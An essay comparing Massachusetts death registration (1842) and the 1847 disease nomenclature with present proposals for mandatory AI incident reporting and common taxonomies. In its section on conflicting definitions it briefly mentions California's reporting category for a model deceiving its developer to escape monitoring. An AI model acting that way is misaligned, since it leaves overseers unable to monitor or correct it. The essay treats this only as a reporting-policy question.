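# Registration of Deaths as a Model for Classifying AI Incidents: The Massachusetts Law of 1842 and Its Limits

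## The 1842 Massachusetts law and the AI records it is compared with

Vital registration is the compulsory public recording of births, marriages and deaths. An Act of 3 March 1842 modernized it in Massachusetts by requiring every town and city clerk to send the state government a yearly return of deaths, listing the disease or other cause of each as far as the clerk could learn it. New York, New Jersey and New Hampshire followed before 1850, according to the Census Bureau's history *Sanitation and Statistics*, which dates the first Massachusetts law a year too early.

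Failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such register. Several organisations collect accounts of them, largely from news stories, and a few recent laws require companies to report the most serious cases. It is an open question whether a general duty to report in common terms would do for AI failures what registration did for deaths. No published proposal for AI appears to use the Massachusetts law as a model. The comparison is still useful because the legislators of 1842 had to decide questions that AI regulators face now: who must report, what the report must contain, whose wording it must use, and what happens to those who don't report.

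### Registration before 1842

Massachusetts had registration laws almost from its founding. In 1639 the colony required the date of every marriage, birth and death to be recorded in a book. Soon afterwards it required parents, masters and executors to bring the names to the town clerk, who sent a yearly transcript to a court. When the Massachusetts and Plymouth colonies united in 1692, the new government dropped the transcripts, after which the records stayed in the towns. The *Report of the Joint Special Committee of the Legislature of Massachusetts*, presented in 1849 by a committee considering further changes to the law, contains the texts of these laws.

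The law in force before the 1842 Act dated from 1835. It required the clerk to record the date of each birth and death he learned of, and the parents' names if he knew them. Parents, householders, the eldest next of kin, the keepers of almshouses, prisons and hospitals, and the masters of ships had to report births and deaths to him. Anyone who failed to do so within six months owed the town up to five dollars. The clerk was paid eight cents an entry and did not have to seek out unreported births and deaths. The law did not require anyone to state the cause of death.

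Robert Gutman, in *Birth and Death Registration in Massachusetts*, judged from the surviving town records that very few communities registered as many as half of their births and deaths. The registers were mainly useful to lawyers. The historian Cassedy writes that they contained almost no causes of death, and that for some two hundred years they supplied documents for probate, the legal settling of a dead person's estate. Towns also used them in disputes over which town had to support a pauper.

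Anyone who wanted to study disease had to gather figures privately. From the 1780s the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked New England towns for "bills of mortality", yearly lists of births and deaths that often gave causes as well. According to the Academy's own account, *The Academy's Early Efforts in Collecting "Bills of Mortality"*, its member Edward Wigglesworth used sixty-two of these bills to estimate life expectancy in Massachusetts and New Hampshire, and the Massachusetts supreme court adopted his tables. The committee of 1849 called the tables "notoriously incorrect"; Wigglesworth had built them from deaths alone, without a count of the living.

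### What the Act required

The 1842 Act kept the existing duties on citizens and added a duty for town clerks. Each May, every clerk had to send a certified copy of the town's record to the Secretary of the Commonwealth, the state official in charge of public records. For births and marriages, the return needed to give only the number. For each death, it had to give the name, sex and age, the occupation if the person was an adult man, and the names of the diseases of which the person had died or was supposed to have died. The clerk had to give the cause of death only so far as he could learn it "from physicians or others".

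The law also required the Secretary to supply blank forms with whatever instructions seemed useful, receive the returns, compile them into tables and report to the legislature every year. The Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' archival guide, *Registry of Vital Records and Statistics*, treats the forwarding of records to the state secretary as the real novelty, since clerks had long had to keep records but had never had to send them to him.

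A clerk who neglected the return owed ten dollars, as much as he earned from 125 entries, and the money went to the town where the neglect had occurred. But the penalty applied only if he sent nothing. A clerk who sent an incomplete return, copied from a book that few townspeople had helped fill, had done what the Act required. This gap matters to anyone adapting the law for another purpose. The legislature replaced the Act after two years of poor returns.

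The Act also contained no list of diseases. It required "the names of the diseases" but did not specify which names were acceptable; the closest it came was to empower the Secretary to send instructions with the forms. Griscom, Shattuck and colleagues (1847) proposed a national list in their *Report* on a nomenclature of diseases for the United States. Massachusetts thus compelled reporting first, and the common vocabulary was a separate, later project. The Act is therefore a precedent for a legal duty to report a cause, but not by itself for a compulsory list of causes.

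### Who wanted the law, and what the legislature cut

Lemuel Shattuck, a Boston statistician, usually gets the credit for the 1842 law. Lawthers (2020), in *Lemuel Shattuck, visionary*, writes that he "secured passage" of it. Shattuck had little formal schooling. He taught in Detroit and Concord, sold books, sat on the Boston city council, and was the main founder of the American Statistical Association in 1839. He certainly wanted registration. A note to an article by Shattuck, in *On the Vital Statistics of Boston*, says people had urged him to present his own plan to the state legislatures.

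He was not alone. The American Academy petitioned in February 1841, citing the causes of disease, the construction of mortality tables, disputes in the probate courts and the growth of the native population. The Massachusetts Medical Society sent a memorandum the same year, asking for stiffer penalties for clerks who failed to collect the information. The memorandum arrived too late for that session and was carried over to the next.

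The doctors had at first meant to do the work themselves, because they thought the town clerks incompetent and poorly motivated. Gutman found in the Society's proceedings that they gave up the idea because their practices did not cover the whole state and they could not have known how many inhabitants their cases came from.

The Statistical Association had been corresponding with its counterpart in London about the English registration system, which dated from 1837. At its request, Shattuck approached the members of the legislative committee in person, which the Association chose to do instead of sending a petition. He therefore lobbied, perhaps effectively, for a measure that the state's leading medical and scientific societies had already asked for, and which became the 1842 Act.

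The committee needed little persuading. Of its five members, the chairman, Appleton Howe, held a Harvard medical degree, William Sawyer had graduated from Harvard's medical school before becoming a merchant, and Johnson Gardner was active in the Medical Society. After a week the committee produced a bill, the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act Relating To The Registry Of Births, Marriages And Deaths*, which was stronger than the law that eventually passed.

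The 1842 bill made the clerk mainly responsible for registration, however unhelpful the townspeople were, and told him to record what he could discover "upon due inquiry". It also required every town to appoint a superintendent of burials, as the larger towns already had. In those towns, nobody could bury a body without the superintendent's presence or permission, and the superintendent reported the deaths to the clerk every week or month. The record therefore no longer depended on a bereaved family remembering to visit the clerk. Gutman considers this arrangement the main reason the larger towns registered deaths more fully than the small ones.

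The legislature amended the bill several times and then postponed it indefinitely. A few days later it sent the bill back to the committee for redrafting, and the new version, which came out in early March, omitted both provisions.

It is less clear why legislators cut them. Gutman offers several explanations. Legislators disliked adding to the cost of the executive branch. The public had a low opinion of doctors, and the state was loosening its supervision of medical practice, so a doctors' bill probably started at a disadvantage. Lawyers, who were numerous and respected in the legislature, thought the existing law nearly good enough for probate. Some members feared that too strict a duty on the officers would get the whole law repealed. That last reason has the best support, since it comes from an American Medical Association volume of 1848. The point about doctors is more of a guess, and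 Gutman's liveliest illustration of it, a legislature that "fairly hooted" at a medical society's registration plan, comes from a Southern state.

### What an AI incident is

Death needs little definition for the purposes of a town clerk. AI failures do, and the definition decides what enters the record at all. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, was still describing "AI incident" as an emerging term in 2024. Its own definition, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, give in full, covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must be of a listed kind:

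- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's definition excludes near misses because it requires that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts alleged "near harm" events as well as alleged harms. This choice affects the size of any count. The Massachusetts clerks did not face it, because nobody proposed registering near-deaths.

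A nomenclature is an agreed list of names for the things recorded, and a taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting those things. The 1847 proposal for diseases included both. Under its nomenclature, everyone would write "consumption" where some had written "phthisis", and its taxonomy placed consumption among the diseases of the organs of respiration. A clerk needs only the nomenclature, because whoever draws up the tables does the sorting.

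Several taxonomies of AI incidents are already in use. Goals, Methods, and Failures sorts incidents by what the system was for, what technique it used and what went wrong technically. A taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, sorts them by the harm done and separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones. The AI Incident Database hosts both of these and others, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

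A count becomes a rate only when it is divided by a denominator, the population or amount of use among which the events occur. The committee of 1849 put the state's deaths in the latest year at about 18,000, including a guess at those that had escaped registration, and its population at about 900,000, or one death for every fifty people. Without the population figure, it could not have compared Massachusetts with anywhere else. The lack of a denominator had spoiled Wigglesworth's tables, and the Medical Society foresaw the same problem when it abandoned its plan to collect records from its own members. If reports of harm from some kind of AI system double in a year, the count alone does not show whether the systems have become more dangerous, twice as many people are using them, or people have become more willing to complain.

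### Where AI incident records come from

Most of the public record of AI incidents begins with the press. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also take submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database publishes a leaderboard of contributors to encourage more. Much like the American Academy with its bills of mortality, these projects gather what others have chosen to print or send, so they probably miss events that no journalist or volunteer noticed.

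Companies that build or run AI systems can use automatic filters and usage logs to see much that outsiders cannot, but they still rely on people to report some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of the cases.

The law is the other source of AI records. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", a narrower class than the OECD's incidents. California requires the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state emergency office, and New York has adopted California's definition. Like the 1842 Act, these laws require a named party to report to a public authority. But they cover only selected kinds of event, whereas the Massachusetts clerk was supposed to report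 every death he knew of, including ordinary ones.

People who want better records of AI failures disagree about what to do next. Some would have governments require everyone who reports to use the same form and the same list of terms, so that analysts can add up cases from different places. Others would keep several taxonomies side by side, because causes and harms are different questions and reasonable people will sort the same event differently. Others would first find out how widely people use these systems, because until then analysts can learn little about how dangerous the systems are, even from a complete and well-sorted count.

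## The case for one required form and one required list of terms

People who want one form and one list of terms for AI failures argue mainly that, without them, analysts cannot tell whether one place, year or kind of system is worse than another. In 1847, an American committee made this argument about deaths in more practical detail than the AI proposals have so far, so its version is the better place to start.

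The committee worked for the National Medical Convention, which founded the American Medical Association in the same year. Its six members, including Shattuck, John Griscom of New York and Edward Jarvis of Dorchester, Massachusetts, were to prepare a national list of disease names for use in a general registration of deaths. The convention could not make anyone use the list, so requiring one takes a law like the Massachusetts Act.

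### One disease under several names

The committee first described what a register could do if its terms were reliable. In Massachusetts in 1845, scarlatina (scarlet fever) accounted for 667 of every 10,000 deaths from known causes. Of every 10,000 deaths, 651 fell in May and 1,095 in September. (September's figure is 68 per cent above May's, but the committee mistakenly put May 68 per cent below September.) With figures like these, people could learn which diseases occurred around them, where and when, and could judge how healthy a place was before settling there.

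All this assumed that clerks in different towns meant the same thing by the same word. The committee had gone through statements of deaths from many parts of the country and found that the same disease had different names in different places, and sometimes in the same place at different dates. It called this "a great evil" and thought accurate comparison would be difficult or impossible while it lasted.

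When clerks and doctors use different names for the same disease, the register can show differences that don't exist. If one town's clerk writes "consumption" and the next town's clerk writes "phthisis", a table that counts the terms separately shows two towns with different diseases. If a new doctor uses a different term from his predecessor, the same table shows an old disease dying out. Misread ages tend to cancel out over thousands of records, but a local habit of naming doesn't, because everybody in the town shares it. The resulting error looks like the real differences the register exists to find.

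### Rules for whoever wrote down the cause

The committee's remedy began with the people filling in the records, who were to use the same name for a disease in every part of the United States. The name had to identify a particular disease, so the committee ruled out "fits", "decline", "inflammation", "infantile disease" and "sudden death" unless the writer added details such as the kind of fits or the cause of the decline. It wanted a single word where one would do, and preferred popular words to learned ones, such as "croup" to "cynanche trachealis". Where no single popular word existed, the writer was to use the technical term, which the committee expected the public to learn with practice.

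Many people die of more than one cause. The committee had the person filling in the certificate put each disease on its own line, in order of appearance, with its duration in days, months or years. Its specimen certificate, for Mary E. Brown, a widowed tailoress of 45 in Salem, lists measles as the primary disease, lasting 21 days, and pneumonia as the secondary disease, lasting 7 days. The 21 days include the 7, so a reader can tell that the pneumonia set in two weeks after the measles.

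The committee also defined when to start counting the duration of an illness. Duration ran from the first well-marked symptoms to death and, for smallpox and other fevers, from the first shivering, not from the later rash. Recording duration as a number removed the need for "acute", "chronic" or "sudden", since one doctor might use the same word for an illness of three days that another used for one of three weeks.

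For a death by violence, the writer was to state the injury and whether it was accidental or intentional. For a poisoning, he was also to state the time between the dose and the death, as in "Oxalic Acid, (accidental,) 20 minutes". He could add what had brought on a disease, such as a wound in the hand before tetanus, but only if this was clearly established. This condition kept guesses about origins out of the record.

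If possible, a physician who had attended the last illness was to certify the cause of death. Otherwise, whoever was best qualified was to do it. The committee split the form in two to spare the doctor trouble. Somebody else could supply the dead person's name, age, occupation and parents, so the doctor only had to sign the part about the disease.

### Twelve classes

The table-maker's job came next, and England already had a list for it. William Farr, who compiled the English mortality statistics, had drawn it up in *Statistical nosology* (1842) for the doctors and registrars who recorded causes of death. He had replaced the older grouping of epidemic, endemic and contagious diseases with a single class that he called "zymotic". The American committee thought his plan the best available and kept its outline.

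Its own version sorted 107 numbered entries into twelve classes. The first class was zymotic diseases, including cholera, measles, smallpox and scarlatina. The second covered diseases of uncertain or general seat, such as cancer and dropsy. The next eight were arranged by the organs of the body: nervous system, respiration, circulation, digestion, urinary organs, generation, locomotion and skin. The eleventh class was old age, and the twelfth was external causes.

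Most of the changes to Farr's list adapted it for American use. "Consumption" replaced "phthisis", and "gravel" replaced "stone". Cholera infantum, which American doctors considered a separate disease, got its own line. The English tables had only three terms for deaths from external causes (intemperance, starvation and violent deaths). The committee wanted more detail, so it listed drowning, lightning, burns, suicide, malpractice and others separately.

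The committee also broke one of its own rules. All contagious diseases were supposed to go in the first class, but it placed puerperal fever, which it called highly contagious, with childbirth because the disease struck only women who had just given birth. A reader who disagreed could move it, since it had its own line and number. The committee made the same point about dysentery, which it classed as zymotic, saying that anyone studying the digestive organs could count it with the other digestive diseases. An important strength of the proposal is that once everyone uses the same specific names, people can disagree about the classes and still work from the same figures.

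The list still includes three of the forbidden terms, "infantile diseases", "inflammation" and "sudden death", each with its own number. The committee said it disliked the first but kept it because so many returns used it, and it expected the counts for all three to fall as diagnosis improved. The alphabetical version of the list also has an "Unknown" entry. The published table would therefore show how often people failed to follow the rules, which is more useful than hiding their vague answers among the precise ones.

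### Two entries on their way to the published table

To link the clerk's book to the table, the committee planned an alphabetical index of every name for a cause of death that it had found in 27 years of mortality bills from Charleston, Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York and Boston, and in recent returns from the inland towns of Massachusetts. The index showed the names to use in capitals. Beside each of the other names, it gave either the preferred name or the number of the line where that name belonged.

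Suppose a clerk writes "angina maligna" because the doctor did. Whoever compiles the table looks up the term, finds it listed with "putrid sore throat" as a synonym for scarlatina, number 13, and adds one death to line 13. The compiler adds a death recorded as "scarlatina" in the next town to the same line, so the two towns' figures can be compared without any loss of information.

Now suppose the clerk has written "bilious affection". The index marks this as vague and offers diarrhoea, line 4, or cholera, line 1, each with a question mark. The compiler is in Boston and can't easily ask the family, who live elsewhere. The committee's instruction was to file names outside the list under something similar, so he guesses. Both lines belong to the zymotic class, so a wrong guess doesn't change the class total, but it does change the count of cholera deaths, which a health officer would care a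 good deal about. For an "affection of the stomach and head", the index suggests either the digestive organs or the brain, which belong to different classes, so the compiler has to guess the class as well.

The two entries show that compulsion would do most good with vague terms such as "bilious affection". The missing fact was available only at the bedside, so nobody can supply it later, whereas clerks with a good index can match synonyms even years afterwards. A list of terms can therefore help with vague entries only if the person who first writes down the cause has to use it.

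The index also gives some idea of how much work it takes to sort out inconsistent wording afterwards. The committee had to work through decades of other people's wording, and one of its members fell ill. It presented only the part of the index covering the start of the alphabet and noted that it meant to complete the rest.

### Why a voluntary list may not be enough

For AI, the fullest version of the case comes from Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Dixon and Frase studied how American hospitals, transport regulators and cybersecurity agencies collect reports of things going wrong, and asked what AI regulators could learn from them.

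The best evidence in the AI literature for requiring a common list comes from hospitals, where a respected but optional list did not produce uniform reporting across the states. The National Quality Forum, a non-profit body, publishes a standard list of "serious reportable events", and more than half of the states have based compulsory reporting on it. But no federal rule requires them to use it as written. Some states adopted it word for word, others added, removed or reworded events, and others used it only as a starting point for their own lists. As a result, analysts have struggled to assemble national figures on medical errors.

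New York made good use of its own reports, although nobody could compare its numbers with another state's. Dixon and Frase report that after an analysis of operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, the state introduced new procedures, and such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. These numbers are small, but the reports were still useful to New York, so Dixon and Frase go too far when they conclude that inconsistent data creates "meaningless data".

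Their evidence for a legal duty is more dramatic. New York's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over roughly the same period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state. The Joint Commission asked only for events that ended in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which may explain part of the gap, but a ratio of more than sixty to one is hard to explain by definitions alone.

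They conclude that one federal authority should set minimum requirements for everyone, with an "authoritative classification system" and some room for the needs of particular sectors. Companies would have to report certain incidents. The scheme is "hybrid" because voluntary reports from industry and reports from the public would supplement the mandatory ones.

### What the proposed forms contain

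Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, went on to specify what a compulsory report should contain. They examined twelve databases and documents on AI harm, found that none covered everything they thought necessary, and put together nine components:

- the type of event, either an incident or a near miss
- the type of harm, in seven categories taken from the OECD
- the mechanism of harm, with technical factors separate from others such as misuse or weak governance
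- severity, broken down into seven factors, including how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can put it right
- technical information about the system
- context, such as the sector, place and dates
- the companies and people involved
- the response
- the ethical impact

Anyone legally required to report would have to complete all nine components. Voluntary reporters would get the same form with optional answers, and members of the public would get a shorter one. The technical component alone would be a large change from present practice, because companies would have to submit system cards, model cards and datasheets, which are standard documents describing an AI system, its underlying model and its training data. Most existing records are based on news reports, which rarely contain such detail. Dixon and Frase also want near misses reported, such as a self-driving car running a stop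 sign at an empty crossroads, since these can reveal what prevented the harm. Like the committee in 1847, they want common components so that records can be compared.

The OECD's form asks for less. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept ten questions that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 more to cover gaps. Of the resulting 29, seven are mandatory:

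- a title
- a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

"Mandatory" here means only that a report is incomplete without an answer. The form doesn't oblige anyone to report, although governments could build such a duty on it. The choice of the seven mandatory questions is also odd compared with a death register, because the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system and the company that made it are all optional. Someone could answer every mandatory question without identifying which system failed, or when. The description or supporting material will often include these facts, but somebody then has to extract them by hand, which is the labour a common form is meant to save. The OECD does let national authorities make more of the questions mandatory.

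Perset and colleagues also argue that countries are only now setting up their reporting schemes, and that aligning them beforehand will take less work than reconciling them later. The unfinished index of 1847 supports this argument, since its compilers were trying to reconcile records that clerks had already written.

The third proposal comes from India. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the fields of the AI Incident Database with those of the AIAAIC Repository and designed a common set of 30, four of which hold details about the submitter and are not public. Of the 26 public fields, the two databases shared only five: an identifier, a title, a date, the developer and the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use). Six appeared in neither, including the cause of the incident, its severity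 and the version of the software. These figures show that the present records don't match. An analyst can match the headings of two databases but can't use them to recover information that neither recorded, such as the software version.

Agarwal and Nene do not mark any field as compulsory, but they supply lists of terms for telecommunications, energy and similar networks, covering six types of incident, four levels of severity, four causes of failure and eight kinds of harm. They think a general list would miss what matters in these sectors, a view slightly at odds with the call for a unified framework. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a separate paper on Indian policy, recommends a legal duty to report high-risk AI incidents, set by rules under India's Telecommunications Act of 2023.

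Supporters of common terms disagree about how much reporting to require. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) would extend the European Union's reporting duty from serious incidents to all types, ideally classified under a common taxonomy. Of the AI proposals, this comes closest to the coverage of a death register. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) would begin by requiring reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest to voluntary reporting. They warn that broad or ambiguous requirements discourage people from reporting or overload the system with inconsistent data. This is a reason to define terms precisely, but also a reason not to require everything at once.

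Fixed lists can also help protect privacy, an argument that the committee of 1847, which used names and street addresses, did not consider. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standard reports use categories instead of narrative, because a written account can identify the people in it. Each category must then be broad enough to hold a fair number of reports. But categories this broad record less detail, as the paper acknowledges, and may obscure the fault as well as people's identities.

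### The rules of 1847 beside the AI proposals

The AI forms follow the committee's rules only in part.

| Rule of 1847 | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same name everywhere | Seven categories of harm; regulators may add lists of causes | Fixed lists for harm, severity and the AI system's role | Lists of incident types, causes and harms for critical digital infrastructure |
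| No vague terms | No counterpart | No counterpart; "other" is allowed if specified | No counterpart |
| Primary and secondary disease, in order | Technical and other factors, in no order | Direct causes and contributing factors, in no order | One field for all causes |
| Duration, from a defined start | Start and end dates; duration of the harm | Date of first known occurrence, optional | One date |
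| Certificate from a physician where possible | No certificate; separate investigators for significant incidents | No certificate; submitters state their role | No certificate; submitters give their name and email |
| Index of synonyms | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |

The match in the first row is weaker than it looks, because the committee had people write a specific name, such as "measles", and left the sorting to whoever made the table. The AI forms mostly ask the reporter to do the sorting, by ticking "physical" or "economic" for the harm and "human error" or "failure to act" for the AI system's role. These are classes, at the level of "diseases of the digestive organs". If they later prove badly chosen, readers can't regroup the ticks as the committee's readers could regroup dysentery. They must go back to the written descriptions, which is reason enough to keep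 them. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, therefore wanted both structured and unstructured data.

The largest omission from these proposals is a list of specific names for AI failures. It should be short enough for a busy engineer to use and precise enough to exclude terms as vague as "fits" is for a cause of death. The proposals also lack an index of synonyms, because one can't be made without a list of preferred names.

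*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), comes closer to the committee's rule against vagueness. It makes the fields describing how a failure happened compulsory, and marks a field as missing where the evidence doesn't support an answer. It also marks cases that fall outside its list of mechanisms. Like the "Unknown" of 1847, these marks make it possible to count what isn't known. "Other (specify)" is less informative, since a reporter may choose it because the list lacks the right term or because he hasn't looked for it.

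The order of causes on a death certificate has no real counterpart in the OECD's categories. The OECD gives six ways in which an AI system can be related to an incident and invites reporters to choose all that apply. One of its examples is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool. The OECD files this under overreliance, but a reporter could fairly tick "direct cause" as well, because the tool's output was wrong. Ticking both would not show which error came first, whereas Mary Brown's certificate showed that measles came before pneumonia. Recording the order preserves that information but does not decide which cause to count. The committee's rules for classification did not settle whether the table should count her under measles, a zymotic disease, or under pneumonia, a disease of the lungs.

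The AI forms are still less precise than the committee was, even about dates. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft template has fields for an incident's start, end and detection but doesn't formally define them. The end might be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and for a faulty benefits algorithm those could be months apart. A one-sentence definition would solve this, as it did for smallpox.

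Certification would be harder to copy. The physician at the bedside had seen the illness, knew the approved names and usually had no reason to hide the cause. In an AI incident, the people who know the system best generally work for the company that built it, which may have a lot to lose. Dixon and Frase therefore propose that an independent agency examine significant incidents after the first report. The agency would be modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and could establish causes that the reporter didn't know or preferred not to give. But it would examine only significant incidents, whereas the committee wanted a doctor's signature on every death where possible.

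## The case against a single required list

Dixon and Frase want one authority to set the categories that everybody uses. The AI Incident Database took the opposite position in 2021, when it published its first complete set of labels. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, the database's founder, McGregor (2021), wrote that it offered no "canonical source of truth", because reasonable people have good grounds for classifying the same event differently. The database already kept several news reports of one event without choosing between them, and would do the same with taxonomies.

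### Three sets of labels for the same events

One case in the AI Incident Database concerns a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated it as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. A policy-maker, an engineer and a student of AI risk would each want to know something different. The database's *List of taxonomies* has entries for the CSET, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) and Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) taxonomies, and the contributors are responsible for their own labels.

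CSET's harm taxonomy is meant for policy-makers, and its annotators first decide whether AI harm occurred. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* requires that somebody or something experienced a harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The annotators also record the sector, how far the system acted without human oversight, and whether it treated people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Two annotators classify each incident separately before others review the result. They found that 59 of 82 incidents in information and communication met the definition, as did 19 of 35 in arts, entertainment and recreation. An organisation with a different definition could fairly reach different totals.

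The GMF taxonomy is for engineers who want to know why a system failed. News reports rarely give the cause, so Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* sets out a way to infer it. For the arrest, the annotator takes the system's goal, translation, directly from the reports. The annotator then looks up earlier translation failures, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and draws on what specialists know about translation software. From these sources the annotator infers how the system worked (a neural network) and what went wrong (too little training data, among other things).

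Annotators mark each GMF label "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if it is only probable. In a trial on 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were "potential", and the average incident had 3.8 technical causes. If the form had required exactly one cause, annotators would have had to leave out most of these causes, and readers could not have told which of the recorded ones were only probable.

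MIT's researchers found the existing lists of AI risks too different to merge, so they built two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. The domain taxonomy has seven areas, including misinformation, privacy and security, and malicious use. The obvious causal answers for the arrest are "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", but someone could reasonably answer "human" to the first because police officers acted on the translation.

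The MIT lists also show that a list made for one purpose can fit another badly. They were designed for risks, which can arise before a system's release. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page counts 958 of 988 incidents as "post-deployment", so the timing label hardly distinguishes them. The domain taxonomy has no category for deaths, financial losses or damage to property. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the labelling tool needed a separate severity scale to record them.

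In 2021, the first edition of CSET's taxonomy covered every incident in the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, later reported 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels, when the database held just over 750. The database has more than doubled since, so unless annotators have labeled many more incidents, each taxonomy now covers only about an eighth of it.

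The gap that Sidhu and colleagues noted in July 2026 existed in the labels on the database's own site. But by November, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* had MIT labels for 1,600 incidents, which the Initiative's *Incident timeline* describes as the whole collection. A language model applies MIT's labels, while people apply the other two sets. MIT's team has checked samples of the model's work but has not finished validating it systematically.

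Full coverage makes it possible to follow a category over time. The MIT labels show fraud, scams and targeted manipulation taking a larger share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, a trend that would be hard to establish from an eighth of the cases. (The trend still does not measure danger, because raw counts, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out, also rise with reporting and use.)

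Supporters of one list can answer that the committee of 1847 proposed one even though it thought no classification of diseases was likely to be "entirely satisfactory, even to one's own mind". The committee reasoned that an imperfect list in general use would still let towns compare their deaths. Agarwal and Nene complain that AI has no such list.

I find this reply convincing for names and much less so for categories.

 

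The three taxonomies can coexist because they all refer to the same numbered incidents and news reports, much as the committee's readers could move dysentery to another class because it had its own line. The database doesn't accept every taxonomy. Under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should not largely duplicate an existing one, its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and its categories should not blame the parties involved. Ideally, its categories should also translate into those of other major taxonomies. The policy therefore allows taxonomies for different purposes but discourages rival lists for the same purpose, which is close to what supporters of a common list want.

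### Events without clear edges

Even a perfect taxonomy can only sort distinct events, and many AI incidents have no obvious boundaries, according to Paeth and colleagues, who had worked on incident reporting for seven years. They reviewed the database's 750 or more incidents and described four kinds of ambiguity.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care and the financial burden on families was severe. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Disinformation campaigns raise the same difficulty because they change over long periods.

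Other failures repeat, as when a translation system makes the same sexist error for any number of users. Reports on accidents involving one model of car often lack the technical details needed to tell the accidents apart. The database's editors have proposed treating such repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they involve the same causes and system and produce similar harms.

A third group of harms affects society as a whole and has no identifiable victim. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate may have been serious. The editors include such cases but find them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

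The last kind of ambiguity comes from missing facts. Outsiders seldom know how a system was set up, and its maker may not know either, because customers can adapt it and logs can be incomplete or destroyed. Saying that an AI system caused a harm also implies that the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can rerun the event to check. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some information would be missing even if the law required reports.

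They also found cases that fit no entry in a list of technical causes. A fraudster's deepfake (a convincing fake video or voice recording) may work as intended, so there is no technical failure to record. Such cases are common. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels on the database's site, 193 were classed under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Detailed definitions and examples help with the remaining disagreements, but CSET's annotators still differed, partly because of their different cultural and personal experience.

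Paeth and colleagues still do not oppose compulsory reporting. They note that aviation and cybersecurity collect reports despite similar uncertainty, and they recommend recording the uncertainty openly, as GMF's marks do. Sidhu and colleagues apply this idea to dates in their template, which requires the reporter to say whether each date is known, estimated or unknown. They also define the end of an incident as the system's return to normal functioning.

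That definition would make dates comparable, though a convention of this kind can't establish a cause. In the Dutch case, it would put the end of the incident at the point when the algorithm was working properly again, even if children were still in foster care.

### Conflicting definitions and coexisting taxonomies

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish disagreement over what counts as an incident from disagreement over how to sort incidents once they are recorded. They think governments must settle the first but can tolerate the second.

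Definitions matter more because they create legal duties. The European Union's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model did this without causing harm, its developer would have to report it in California, but it would not count as a serious incident under the European definition. Totals from the two places would differ even if their AI systems behaved identically.

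Death registration had a small version of this problem. The alphabetical list of 1847 has an entry for "still born", so a town that left stillbirths out of its register would have looked healthier than a neighbour that included them. Rearranging the twelve classes could not have corrected the difference.

Taxonomies, by contrast, can describe different aspects of the same incident, as GMF and CSET's harm taxonomy do. Sidhu and colleagues see no need to choose between them.

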